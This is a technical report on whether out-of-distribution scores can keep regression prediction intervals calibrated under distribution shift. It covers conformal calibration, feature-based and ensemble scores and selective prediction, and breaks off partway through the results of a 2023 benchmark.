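# Out-of-distribution scores as uncertainty estimates for regression, and whether ranking methods is enough to show progress

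## Prediction intervals, changing data and the two questions

In regression, a machine learning model predicts a number from an input, such as a person's age from a brain scan or the carbon monoxide level in a street from the readings of a cheap sensor. Predictions are almost always somewhat wrong, so many regression models also output a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, often 90%. These intervals can become badly unreliable when the input is unlike the training data. One proposed remedy is to use out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, which are meant to be higher the less an input resembles the training data. Researchers built most of these scores for image classifiers. Whether they are also useful for judging the error of a predicted number is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how usefulness is measured.

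Cardiologists use ultrasound images to estimate the volume of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and a neural network can learn to do the same. Suppose that for one patient the network outputs 60 ml, with a 90% prediction interval from 47 to 73 ml. A doctor would like to know whether to believe that interval, but one patient's result cannot show whether they should. If the true volume turns out to be 80 ml, the interval has missed, but a 90% interval should miss one time in ten.

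### Coverage and length

Checking the intervals therefore takes many patients. Let a test set hold N images x₁, …, x_N with known volumes y₁, …, y_N, and let the interval for image x run from L(x) to U(x). Coverage is the share of test images whose true volume lies inside the interval:

coverage = (1/N) · Σ 1{L(xᵢ) ≤ yᵢ ≤ U(xᵢ)}

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The nominal level, 1 − α, is the coverage the intervals should have, where α is the tolerated share of misses, so α = 0.1 for 90% intervals. Intervals are calibrated if their coverage equals the nominal level, overconfident if it is lower, and conservative if it is higher. Being conservative is usually the less serious error. If the 90% intervals contain the true volume for 740 of 1,000 patients, coverage is 74%, so the intervals are overconfident, with a coverage shortfall of 16 percentage points.

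A method can have high coverage and still be uninformative. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the true value. If a method gives that interval to nine patients in ten and an interval of negative volumes to the tenth, its coverage is exactly 90%, but it tells doctors nothing useful. The problem also occurs in practice. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) found Gaussian processes, a classical statistical method, reaching full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the entire range of the target. Interval length, U(x) − L(x), therefore has to be reported with coverage. Shorter intervals are better only among methods that have the required coverage, since any method can produce short intervals that miss the true value.

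### Three ways to make an interval

The most direct approach is to have the network output the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the volume. Ninety per cent of such a distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the interval is μ ± 1.645σ. With μ = 60 and σ = 8, that gives 46.8 to 73.2 ml, the interval of the patient above. The training data contain no correct value for σ, so the network learns it by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one image is, up to a constant, log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The fraction becomes large when σ is small compared with the error, while the logarithm grows as σ increases. The sum is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so over many similar images σ settles near their typical error.

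Quantile regression does not assume a bell curve. One output of the network estimates the 5% quantile, the volume that 5% of such patients fall below, another estimates the 95% quantile, and the interval runs from one to the other. Training uses the pinball loss, which weights errors differently depending on their direction. For the upper end, each millilitre by which the true volume exceeds the output adds 0.95 to the loss, and each millilitre by which it falls short adds 0.05. Because of this nineteen-to-one ratio, the average loss is lowest when only 5% of true volumes exceed the upper end. The weights are swapped for the lower end.

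Both constructions describe scatter in the data (aleatoric uncertainty, in the jargon). Neither has a term for the network's own ignorance, its epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble tries to supply one. It consists of several networks, often five, that differ in their random starting weights. With Gaussian outputs μᵢ and σᵢ from M networks, the combined mean μ̂ is the average of the μᵢ, and the combined variance is

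σ̂² = (1/M) · Σ [(μ̂ − μᵢ)² + σᵢ²]

Say five networks output means of 56, 58, 60, 62 and 64 ml, each with σᵢ = 8. Their disagreement adds only 8 to the average variance of 64, so the interval grows from ±13.2 to ±14.0 ml. On a strange image the means might be 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 ml. Then the disagreement adds 200 and the interval doubles to about ±26.7 ml. The hope is that the networks will disagree like this on unfamiliar images, but Lawal and colleagues point out that they can also agree far from the training data if they happen to extrapolate in the same way.

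None of these methods guarantees that a 90% prediction interval will contain the true value 90% of the time, even on familiar data. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, compared Bayesian, ensemble, direct and conformal intervals on data without any shift and found that performance varied widely between datasets. To fix the methods that did poorly, they added a conformal calibration step.

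### Conformal calibration, step by step

Conformal calibration ignores what a network outputs about its own uncertainty, or at least does not trust it, and sets the width from errors on held-out data. The version in common use is split conformal prediction. With ten held-out patients and α = 0.1 it goes like this:

1. Run the finished network on the ten patients, none of whom appeared in training, and record the absolute errors (residuals). Made-up values in ml: 4, 9, 1, 17, 6, 3, 12, 2, 8, 5.
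2. Sort them: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 17.
3. Compute the rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where n is the number of residuals and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10.
4. Read off the residual at that rank. The tenth smallest is 17 ml; call it q.
5. For every new patient, output the prediction ± q. A prediction of 60 ml gets the interval from 43 to 77 ml.

Nine of the ten residuals are at most 12 ml, but the interval uses the largest, 17 ml, because it has to cover a new, eleventh patient. If the new patient's error and the ten known ones come from the same source and there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the eleven. It is therefore at most 12 ml with probability 9/11, about 82%, which is too low, and at most 17 ml with probability 10/11, about 91%.

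The same argument works for any n. It shows that the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, a guarantee that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states and proves. Without ties, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so with 1,000 calibration patients it lies between 90% and 90.1% for a 90% interval. The guarantee holds even if the network is terrible, because large residuals produce long intervals. However, the rank exists only if α ≥ 1/(n + 1), as *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021) explains. Ten residuals are enough for a 90% interval, but a 95% interval needs at least nineteen. With too few residuals, only an infinite interval keeps the guarantee.

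All of this assumes exchangeability. Random quantities Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Here, that means shuffling the calibration patients and the new patient together would not change the joint distribution of their data. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed list of patients, although those are not independent.

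The argument needs exchangeability only for the claim that the new error is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks, and the rest is sorting and counting. The ten patients must be absent from training because a network tends to have smaller errors on images it has already fitted, so their errors would not be exchangeable with the new one. Medical work from November 2026 still relies on the same condition, for instance *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction in knowledge-based radiotherapy planning* (2026).

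The intervals don't have to have constant width. Dividing each residual by the network's σ before sorting gives intervals of μ ± qσ, which are wider where the network's σ is larger. The same procedure can also adjust quantile intervals, by moving both ends outwards or inwards by the same amount. The guarantee holds for all of these intervals.

The guarantee applies to average coverage over patients. If coverage is 95% for the 80% of patients with hearts of normal size and 70% for the 20% with enlarged hearts, the average is 90% and the guarantee is satisfied. A procedure that achieved 90% coverage for each possible image, whatever the distribution of the data, would need intervals of infinite average length (unless exact images recur). However, calibrating each group separately can achieve the desired coverage within a few fixed groups.

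### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and calibrate a model and the data it is later used on. In the heart example above, if the network is moved to a clinic where 80% of patients have enlarged hearts, average coverage drops from 90% to 75%, even though coverage within each group stays the same.

This is a change in the inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift: different images arrive, while the relation between an image and its volume stays put. A real system for measuring hearts gives a sense of scale. In *High-Throughput Precision Phenotyping of Left Ventricular Hypertrophy With Cardiovascular Deep Learning*, the average error on the internal diameter of the left ventricle was 2.4 mm on held-out videos from one health system and 4.5 mm on an external collection. An interval with its width fixed by errors of the smaller size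 would miss far too often on the external videos. (Some of the increase could reflect different measuring habits among the experts who annotated them, and that would be a shift of another kind.)

The other kind, conditional shift, is a change in how the target depends on the inputs. Lawal and colleagues give the example of a low-cost air-quality sensor beside an Italian city road. They trained models on data from before 1 December 2004 to convert the sensor's readings into carbon monoxide concentrations, then applied them to data from the winter that followed. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, so the inputs looked ordinary. But winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had changed the concentration that a given reading corresponded to. For the heart network, the equivalent would be a hospital adopting a new convention for tracing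 the edge of the chamber. The same images would then be paired with different volumes, a change that no score computed from the image alone can detect.

There is also label shift, in which the frequencies of the target values change but the inputs that go with each value stay the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. Real cases are often mixtures of different shifts. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) trains networks on images of hearts at the end of contraction, when the ventricle is small, and tests them on images of hearts just before contraction, when it is large. This split changes both the target volumes and the input images.

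A shift in the data can reduce coverage substantially. On random splits of seven engineering datasets, with a nominal level of 95%, the conformal methods that Lawal and colleagues tested covered at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset. Under their hardest shifts, mean coverage was between 40% and 75% for the eleven methods that always return an interval, including the conformal ones.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total-variation distances, where total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Each distance compares the list of residuals before and after the new point trades places with one calibration point. Because the distances use residuals rather than raw data, images can look very different without reducing coverage, provided the errors on them behave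 as before. Familiar-looking images can also come with much worse errors. Computing residuals requires true values, which a clinic lacks for a new patient.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when only the inputs change, the guarantee can be restored by weighting each calibration residual in proportion to how many times more likely its input is in the new data than in the old. This requires knowing those ratios or estimating them well, and the new inputs must fall in regions the old data covered. For example, if the calibration images show only small hearts, no weighting can supply residuals for large ones.

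### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Even without true volumes, one can at least check whether a new image resembles the training images. This is called OOD detection. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, treats it as a yes-or-no decision, where an input is called OOD if its score reaches a threshold.

Research on out-of-distribution detection developed around classifiers. A network trained to tell cats from dogs has to divide its probability between the two even when the picture shows a fox, so a new class provides both a clear case of failure and a clear definition of "unfamiliar". Test data are also easy to get. Researchers can train on handwritten digits and test on pictures of clothing, or leave one class out of training and include it in the test. A classifier's class probabilities already provide a crude score, since a low top probability suggests doubt.

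Regression has no classes to leave out, so it is unclear what counts as out-of-distribution. If the training hearts held around 40 ml, a heart of 86 ml could be unfamiliar or just large. A network that outputs a single volume also provides nothing like a class probability. Valdenegro-Toro suggests using the standard deviation of the predicted distribution as the score, but this already sets the width of a Gaussian interval, so it adds no new information.

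The usual measure of an OOD score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD images score 3, 5 and 6. The OOD image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

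A method with a high AUROC can still give low uncertainty to some out-of-distribution inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a digit classifier that separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, but some of the clothing pictures received very low uncertainty. A more basic problem for regression is that AUROC doesn't measure whether prediction intervals have the right length. It depends only on the order of the scores, and its calculation doesn't use predictions, true volumes or intervals. If the scores were used as interval lengths, multiplying them all by a thousand would make every interval a thousand times longer without changing the AUROC.

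### The two questions

This report addresses two questions. Can out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, built to flag unfamiliar inputs for classifiers, keep a regression model's 90% intervals at 90% coverage when the data change? And if one method beats another, does that show whether either has the coverage it should? The questions are separate because a score's usefulness doesn't depend on how well it was tested. Gustafsson and colleagues addressed both in their 2023 benchmark paper, where methods that used OOD scores did well against the alternatives but were still overconfident on many of the datasets. They concluded that comparing methods is not enough to track progress, and that benchmarks must also measure absolute performance.

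## How out-of-distribution scores are computed and which carry over to regression

In a neural network that measures hearts, most of the layers turn the image x into a feature vector g(x), a list of numbers that summarises the image, and the final layers turn that list into a volume. The list has 512 numbers in the networks that Gustafsson and colleagues trained. A classifier has the same structure but outputs one number per class, called a logit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the common scores for trained classifiers into those that use logits and those that use features. This division largely determines which scores can be used for regression. The sign of the scores varies between papers, but here a higher score always means a less familiar input.

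### Scores from class outputs

A classifier turns its logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Four popular scores are computed from the logits or probabilities, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists their formulas among many others. The table applies the four scores to a cat-or-dog classifier and two made-up images, with the temperature T set to 1 in the energy score. The last column gives each score's value for a network with a single output z.

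| Score | Formula | Logits (4, 0) | Logits (1, −3) | Single output z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −max pₖ | −0.98 | −0.98 | −1 |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ log pₖ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Maximum logit | −max zₖ | −4 | −1 | −z |
| Energy | −T log Σ exp(zₖ/T) | −4.02 | −1.02 | −z |

Both images get probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, because subtracting 3 from every logit cancels out in the softmax. The maximum logit and the energy do change, so they can separate images with identical probabilities.

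The last column shows why none of these scores work for regression. With one output, the softmax divides exp(z) by itself, so the probability is 1 and the entropy is 0 for every input. The maximum logit and the energy both reduce to the prediction with its sign reversed. For a network that predicts heart size, either score would rank the smallest hearts as the most out-of-distribution and the largest as the least, regardless of the training data.

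One way around this is to give the regression network an output like a classifier's. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of OOD detectors, did this for estimating age from photographs of faces. On each set of unfamiliar images, at least one of three simple detectors beat guessing by about 10%. *OpenOOD v1.5* says this may not be "extremely satisfying".

If a network outputs a Gaussian, the entropy of that Gaussian is log σ plus a constant, so it ranks inputs exactly as σ does. If σ is the same for all inputs, entropy cannot rank them, as *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021) points out.

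### Scores from features

Feature scores compare g(x) with the feature vectors of the training images and don't use the network's output. Collecting these vectors takes one run of the network over the training set.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far g(x) lies from the nearest class average. Let μ_c be the mean feature vector of class c and Σ a covariance matrix that all classes share. Then

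score(x) = min over c of (g(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 10 adds 1 to the score for the first feature and 100 for the second. The shared covariance is a strong assumption. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that where the score works badly, feature vectors often vary in length much more than the assumption allows, and that rescaling every vector to length 1 helps.

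A more flexible option is to fit a probability density to the training features and score an input by how low the density is at g(x). Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, used a Gaussian mixture with one component per class:

q(g(x)) = Σ_c π_c · N(g(x); μ_c, Σ_c),  score(x) = −log q(g(x))

Here π_c is the share of training images in class c, and each class has its own mean and covariance. They trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Feature density had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks.

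Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescaled all feature vectors to length 1 and took the distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest training vector. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and compared the method with Mahalanobis on the same CIFAR-10 network. Averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images, the nearest-neighbour score let 29% through and Mahalanobis 38%. Mahalanobis did far better on house numbers (9% against 28%) but far worse on photographs of scenes from the LSUN dataset (68% against 19%).

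Gustafsson and colleagues use the mean distance to the k nearest training vectors instead. To see how that works, suppose feature vectors had only two numbers and four training images sat at (0, 0), (0, 2), (8, 0) and (8, 2). Two new images arrive, P at (4, 1) and Q at (0, 3). With k = 2 and ordinary distances:

- P is √17 ≈ 4.1 away from all four training points, so its score is 4.1.
- Q is 1 away from (0, 2) and 3 away from (0, 0), and more than 8 from the others, so its score is 2. (The k-th distance of Sun and colleagues would be 3.)

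P therefore counts as the more unusual image. A Mahalanobis distance with a single mean ranks the two images the other way round. The mean of the four points is (4, 1), with a variance of 16 horizontally and 1 vertically, so P scores 0, the lowest possible score, and Q scores 16/16 + 4/1 = 5. If the left pair were small hearts and the right pair large ones, P might be a medium heart, which the training set lacks. A mixture with one narrow Gaussian around each pair would rank P and Q as the nearest-neighbour score does.

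The example did not use class labels. Nearest neighbours never needs them, Mahalanobis distance can use a single mean for the whole training set, and a mixture can have any number of components. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020) warn in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* that one Gaussian may be too rigid for the features of a whole dataset, which is the problem P illustrates. They instead estimated a separate smooth density for each feature channel, and applied the method to classifiers and to networks that outline structures in brain scans.

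### Disagreement within an ensemble

Ensembles provide another score that needs no classes. In regression it is the part of the combined variance σ̂² that comes from the networks' disagreement:

score(x) = (1/M) · Σ (μ̂ − μᵢ)²

In the earlier example, the five heart networks have a score of 8 squared millilitres on the ordinary image and 200 squared millilitres on the strange one. Feature distances and densities lack such a scale, so a nearest-neighbour distance of 4.1 does not correspond to any number of millilitres.

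The counterpart for classifiers is mutual information, the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average of the individual entropies. If two networks both output 50% cat and 50% dog for an ambiguous picture, the mutual information is 0 because their predictions match. If one outputs 100% cat and the other 100% dog, it is log 2, about 0.69. The averaged probabilities are 50:50 in both cases, so their entropy alone can't distinguish the two. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that if one input has clearly higher mutual information than another but about the same total entropy, at least one network in the ensemble must give it the lower softmax entropy. A single network's entropy can therefore rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

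In regression, the variance of the predicted mean was the default OOD score for some time. *SDE-Net* (2020) used it for every method in its regression experiments and noted that few works had studied OOD detection for regression. The main drawback of this score is the computation needed to train and run several networks.

### The move to regression

In 2020, Pleiss, Souza and colleagues applied feature density to regression in *Neural Network Out-of-Distribution Detection for Regression Tasks*. The same year, *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* tested the density of hidden-layer features as an uncertainty measure on both classifiers and regression models. Gustafsson and colleagues' 2023 regression benchmark used two scores that had been developed on classifiers, one by Mukhoti and colleagues and the other by Sun and colleagues.

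Regression has no classes to define the components, so Gustafsson and colleagues used a fitting algorithm to place four Gaussians, each with a full covariance matrix. A full covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries, which is a lot to estimate from the 6,592 training images in their smallest dataset. Using two or eight components instead made no consistent difference. For the nearest-neighbour score, they averaged over k = 10 neighbours and measured distance by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Using 5 or 20 neighbours, or ordinary distance, also changed little.

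The results barely depend on these settings, which is mildly reassuring. But this also suggests that if the scores fail, better tuning is unlikely to help, and that the features themselves are worth examining.

### What a regression network keeps

A classifier's feature vectors tend to form one cluster per class, and Mukhoti and colleagues fit a Gaussian to each. Regression has no such clusters because its targets are continuous. For example, a heart of 60 ml has neighbours at 59 and 61 ml, and no natural boundary separates them.

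The features of a regression network can also occupy very little of the space available to them. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) found that the last-layer feature vectors gather close to a subspace with as many dimensions as there are targets, which is a line when there is one target. In the paper's theoretical model, this collapse happens only with regularisation, a penalty on large weights or features. The heart networks of Gustafsson and colleagues have two more layers after g(x), so a result about the last layer might not apply to g(x). But *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) found the same pattern in earlier layers of several types of model.

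Whether such a line hurts an OOD score depends on where unfamiliar images land. Those that land off the line are easy to spot because the training features hardly vary in that direction, but the score can't distinguish those that land on it among the training images. If the line passes through the origin, all points on the same side of the origin have the same direction, so cosine similarity would put a heart of 40 ml and one of 86 ml at distance zero. Gustafsson and colleagues got very similar results with ordinary distance, so their networks probably weren't in this extreme state.

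The more serious problem is feature collapse, in which different inputs have the same feature vector. This is distinct from the collapse onto a line, which concerns only the training features. A heart network is trained to predict volumes, so it can discard any information that doesn't help with that. If its only feature were the number of dark pixels, a photograph of a coin with as many dark pixels as some training heart would get the same feature as that heart, and a nearest-neighbour distance of zero. No other function of g(x) could tell the two images apart, because it would give both the same score.

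Classifiers have this problem too. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs overlapped so much with those for cats that the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

### Spectral normalisation

The usual remedy is to train the network so that distances between inputs survive in the features. Mukhoti and colleagues state the requirement as a pair of bounds, for any two inputs x and x′:

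K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between inputs in the outer terms and between feature vectors in the middle term, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from being mapped to the same feature vector, and the upper bound prevents a tiny change in the image from causing a huge change in the features.

Spectral normalisation enforces the upper bound by dividing each layer's weights by their spectral norm throughout training, so that no layer can stretch distances. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines the spectral norm of a matrix as its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation alone does not prevent collapse. If a layer scales one direction by 3 and another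 by 0.5, its spectral norm is 3, and dividing by 3 changes the factors to 1 and 0.17, so the second direction shrinks even further.

The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes x + h(x). Suppose normalisation ensures that h maps two inputs at distance d to points at most 0.8d apart. The layer's outputs are then at least d − 0.8d = 0.2d apart, and at most 1.8d. Different inputs therefore remain distinct through any number of such layers, though the guaranteed minimum distance shrinks with each one.

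Real networks can only approximate this. An image of 64 × 64 pixels has at least 4,096 numbers and the feature vector has 512, so any continuous function from images to feature vectors must give some different images the same features. The hope is that these images will not occur in practice.

There is some evidence that the method helps classifiers. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) used a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in interleaving half-moons. A model with a plain feed-forward network made confident predictions even far from all training points. Replacing that network with a spectrally normalised residual network made the predictions there uncertain.

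Mukhoti and colleagues saw something similar with networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. The feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two networks without residual connections, and were better separated in a residual network with spectral normalisation. The residual network differed from the other two in both architecture and normalisation, and they acknowledge that residual connections alone may contribute to the separation.

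For regression the evidence is weaker. Gustafsson and colleagues added spectral normalisation to the networks used for their mixture score and observed no significant improvement. Feature collapse may not have been what limited the score, or the normalisation may have failed to prevent it, and the experiment doesn't show which. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* instead added a loss term that makes the features retain more information. This improved OOD detection, but the results for calibration close to the training data were less clear-cut.

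### A test on materials

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested how well the feature scores transfer on a much larger scale. They trained graph neural networks, which take a crystal's atoms and bonds as input, to predict properties such as stiffness or refractive index. They trained each network on one group of materials and tested it on another, such as carbides or cubic crystals. The benchmark has 264 combinations of property, network and material group, and 15 detectors, including nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density. For ViM, a detector from image classification, they could use only half of the formula because the other half needs class logits.

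All 15 detectors were close to guessing. The best, based on cosine similarity to the nearest training vector, had a mean AUROC of 0.531.

To find out whether the scores or the features were at fault, Yu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on feature vectors labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Real detectors don't have such labels, so this probe shows roughly how much a better score could improve detection. In a few settings it separated the groups almost perfectly, so the features contained information that the detectors had failed to use. But its median AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance, so in the typical setting the features contained no difference between the groups that a linear classifier could detect. A small nonlinear classifier did no better.

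One would expect this from networks that discard whatever doesn't help predict the target, and it counts against feature scores in general. However, the networks were less accurate on the unfamiliar group in only 153 of the 264 settings, so many of the missed shifts did little harm. The result also comes from crystals rather than images, so it may not hold for a heart network.

### Scores designed for regression

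A few recent methods start from regression instead of adapting a classifier's score to it. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, still borrow, extending a detector based on the activity of individual neurons. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, depart further from the feature scores, because their score includes the prediction. With ŷ for the network's output, it is

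score(x) = −log p(x, ŷ) = −log p(x) − log p(ŷ | x)

where p is the joint density of inputs and true targets in the training data. The term −log p(x) is large when the input is unusual, and −log p(ŷ | x) is large when the prediction is unusual for that input. Suppose an image looks ordinary, but the network outputs 150 ml where similar training images came with about 60. Then the second term is large even though the first is not. Distances and densities of feature vectors have no such term.

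The density p is unknown, so Raonić and colleagues estimate it with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic data:

1. Train the regression network in the normal way.
2. Separately, train a diffusion model on the training pairs (x, y). This step doesn't involve the regression network.
3. For a new input, compute the prediction ŷ.
4. Trace the pair (x, ŷ) back to noise through the diffusion model, which yields an estimate of log p(x, ŷ).

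Computing the score does not require the true target for the new input. A derivation that the paper presents only as a heuristic suggests that the logarithm of the prediction error is at most a constant minus log p(x, ŷ), so errors should be small where the joint density is high. The experiments support this fairly well. On simulated waves, low likelihood was associated with large errors for four regression architectures, all scored with the same diffusion model. The paper also reports strong correlations for fluid flow and for forecasting humidity from satellite data.

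It is less clear how well the score would work for a single number like a heart volume. In the wave problem, the target is a field with a value at every grid point, so it is similar in size to the input. An ultrasound image has thousands of pixels but only one volume, so the term for the image could easily outweigh the term for the prediction. Image likelihoods are also unreliable on their own. Li and colleagues note that generative models have sometimes assigned higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

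## Withholding predictions on unfamiliar inputs

A score can rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar even if it can't be converted into millilitres. The simplest way to use that ranking is selective prediction, which means withholding predictions for inputs beyond some threshold. The heart network would then output volumes for ordinary images and leave the unusual ones to a cardiologist. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) traces the idea back to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections, and notes that researchers have explored it much less for regression than for classification.

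### How selective prediction works

The version that Gustafsson and colleagues tested needs a trained network that outputs intervals, a score, and a set of validation images that the network did not train on. It goes like this:

1. Compute the score of every validation image.
2. Set a threshold τ at the 95% quantile of these scores, so that 95% of the validation images score at or below τ.
3. Compute the score of each new image. If it is at most τ, output the predicted volume and its interval. If it is higher, reject the image and output nothing.
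4. On a test set with known volumes, compute coverage over the answered images only, and report it together with the prediction rate, which is the share of images answered.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the gate. They use no true volumes from the new hospital, so a clinic could run them. The 95% in step 2 follows the OOD detection convention that Sun and colleagues used. If the new images resemble the validation images, the prediction rate will be close to 95%. A much lower rate is a sign of shift that the clinic can see before measuring any volumes.

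For example, 1,000 images might arrive from another hospital. The gate answers 700 of them, and 630 of those intervals contain the true volume. Coverage is then 630/700, or 90%, at a prediction rate of 70%. The 300 rejected images don't count for or against the method, which is why coverage is hard to interpret without the prediction rate. A gate that answered ten images and got nine right would also have 90% coverage. (Much of the literature, including *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), uses "coverage" for what is called the prediction rate here.)

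Conformal calibration does not guarantee 90% coverage on the answered images, even without a shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage on a selected subset may be far lower than the guaranteed average. If the gate let through only the enlarged hearts in the earlier example, coverage would be 70%. They describe correcting this by computing the interval width from only the calibration points that pass the same selection.

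Gustafsson and colleagues calibrated on all validation images instead, but this can't have lowered coverage much. Their intervals cover exactly 90% of the validation images, and the gate rejects 5% of them. Even if every rejected image had a correct interval, coverage on the rest would be 85/95, or 89.5%. Any large shortfall on the test images must therefore have another cause.

### The 2023 benchmark

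Gustafsson and colleagues assembled eight image datasets, two synthetic and six real, to test whether gates keep intervals calibrated when the data change. They added two variants of each synthetic dataset, for a total of twelve. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and is paired with one number to predict.

| Dataset | Number to predict | Training and validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Cells in a synthetic microscope image | 1 to 200 cells | The same range |
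| Cells-Tails | As above | 51 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells |
| Cells-Gap | As above | 1 to 49 and 151 to 200 cells | 1 to 200 cells |
| ChairAngle | Angle of a computer-rendered chair | 0° to 90° | The same range |
| ChairAngle-Tails | As above | 15° to 75° | 0° to 90° |
| ChairAngle-Gap | As above | 0° to 30° and 60° to 90° | 0° to 90° |
| AssetWealth | Wealth index of an area in a satellite image | Some African countries | Other African countries |
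| VentricularVolume | Volume of the left ventricle in an ultrasound image | Hearts at the end of contraction | Hearts just before contraction |
| BrainTumourPixels | Tumour pixels in a slice of a brain scan | Randomly chosen scans | Other scans from the same collection |
| SkinLesionPixels | Lesion pixels in a close-up of skin | Images from Austria | Images from Australia |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | Pixels of cell nuclei in stained tissue | Two collections | A third collection, from other institutions |
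| AerialBuildingPixels | Building pixels in an aerial photograph | Austin and Chicago | West Tyrol, a rural part of Austria |

Cells and ChairAngle have no shift and provide a baseline. BrainTumourPixels has little shift because the split between scans is random. The training sets range from 6,592 images (skin) to 20,614 (brain scans).

Ten methods took part, all built on ResNet34, a widely used image network that is cheap to train by current standards. Five of them answer every input:

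- conformal prediction with constant width
- quantile regression
- a Gaussian network
- an ensemble of five networks that output only a prediction, with interval lengths set by their disagreement
- an ensemble of five Gaussian networks

The other five methods use a score to decide when to withhold a prediction. Gustafsson and colleagues paired the single Gaussian network with each of three scores: the mixture density of its features, the distance to the nearest neighbours, and its own predicted variance σ². They paired the Gaussian ensemble with either the mixture density averaged over its members or the disagreement between the members' means.

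They trained 20 networks for each method and dataset, using the same settings throughout, and averaged the results of five chosen at random. To form an ensemble, they drew five of the 20 networks, and they repeated this draw five times.

Before testing, they recalibrated all intervals on the validation images. For each image, they computed how far the true value lay outside the interval, or, if it lay inside, its distance to the nearest end with a minus sign. For an interval from 47 to 73 ml, the result is 7 if the true volume is 80 ml and −3 if it is 70 ml. They then moved both ends of every interval outwards by the 90% quantile of these values, or inwards if the quantile was negative. This removes the networks' miscalibration on familiar data, so if coverage on the test images is far from 90%, the change in the data is responsible.

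### Coverage when every input gets an answer

On the two baseline datasets, all five ungated methods had coverage between 89.9% and 91.2%. On Cells-Tails, it was between 50% and 59%. Half of the counts from 1 to 200 in that dataset lie outside the training range, so coverage would be roughly this low if the intervals still worked inside the range and mostly missed outside it. On the other three shifted synthetic datasets, coverage was between 61% and 75%.

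Gustafsson and colleagues also created intermediate versions of Cells-Tails, in which the test range extends less far beyond the training range. Coverage fell step by step as the test range widened. A similar series for ChairAngle-Gap gave the same result.
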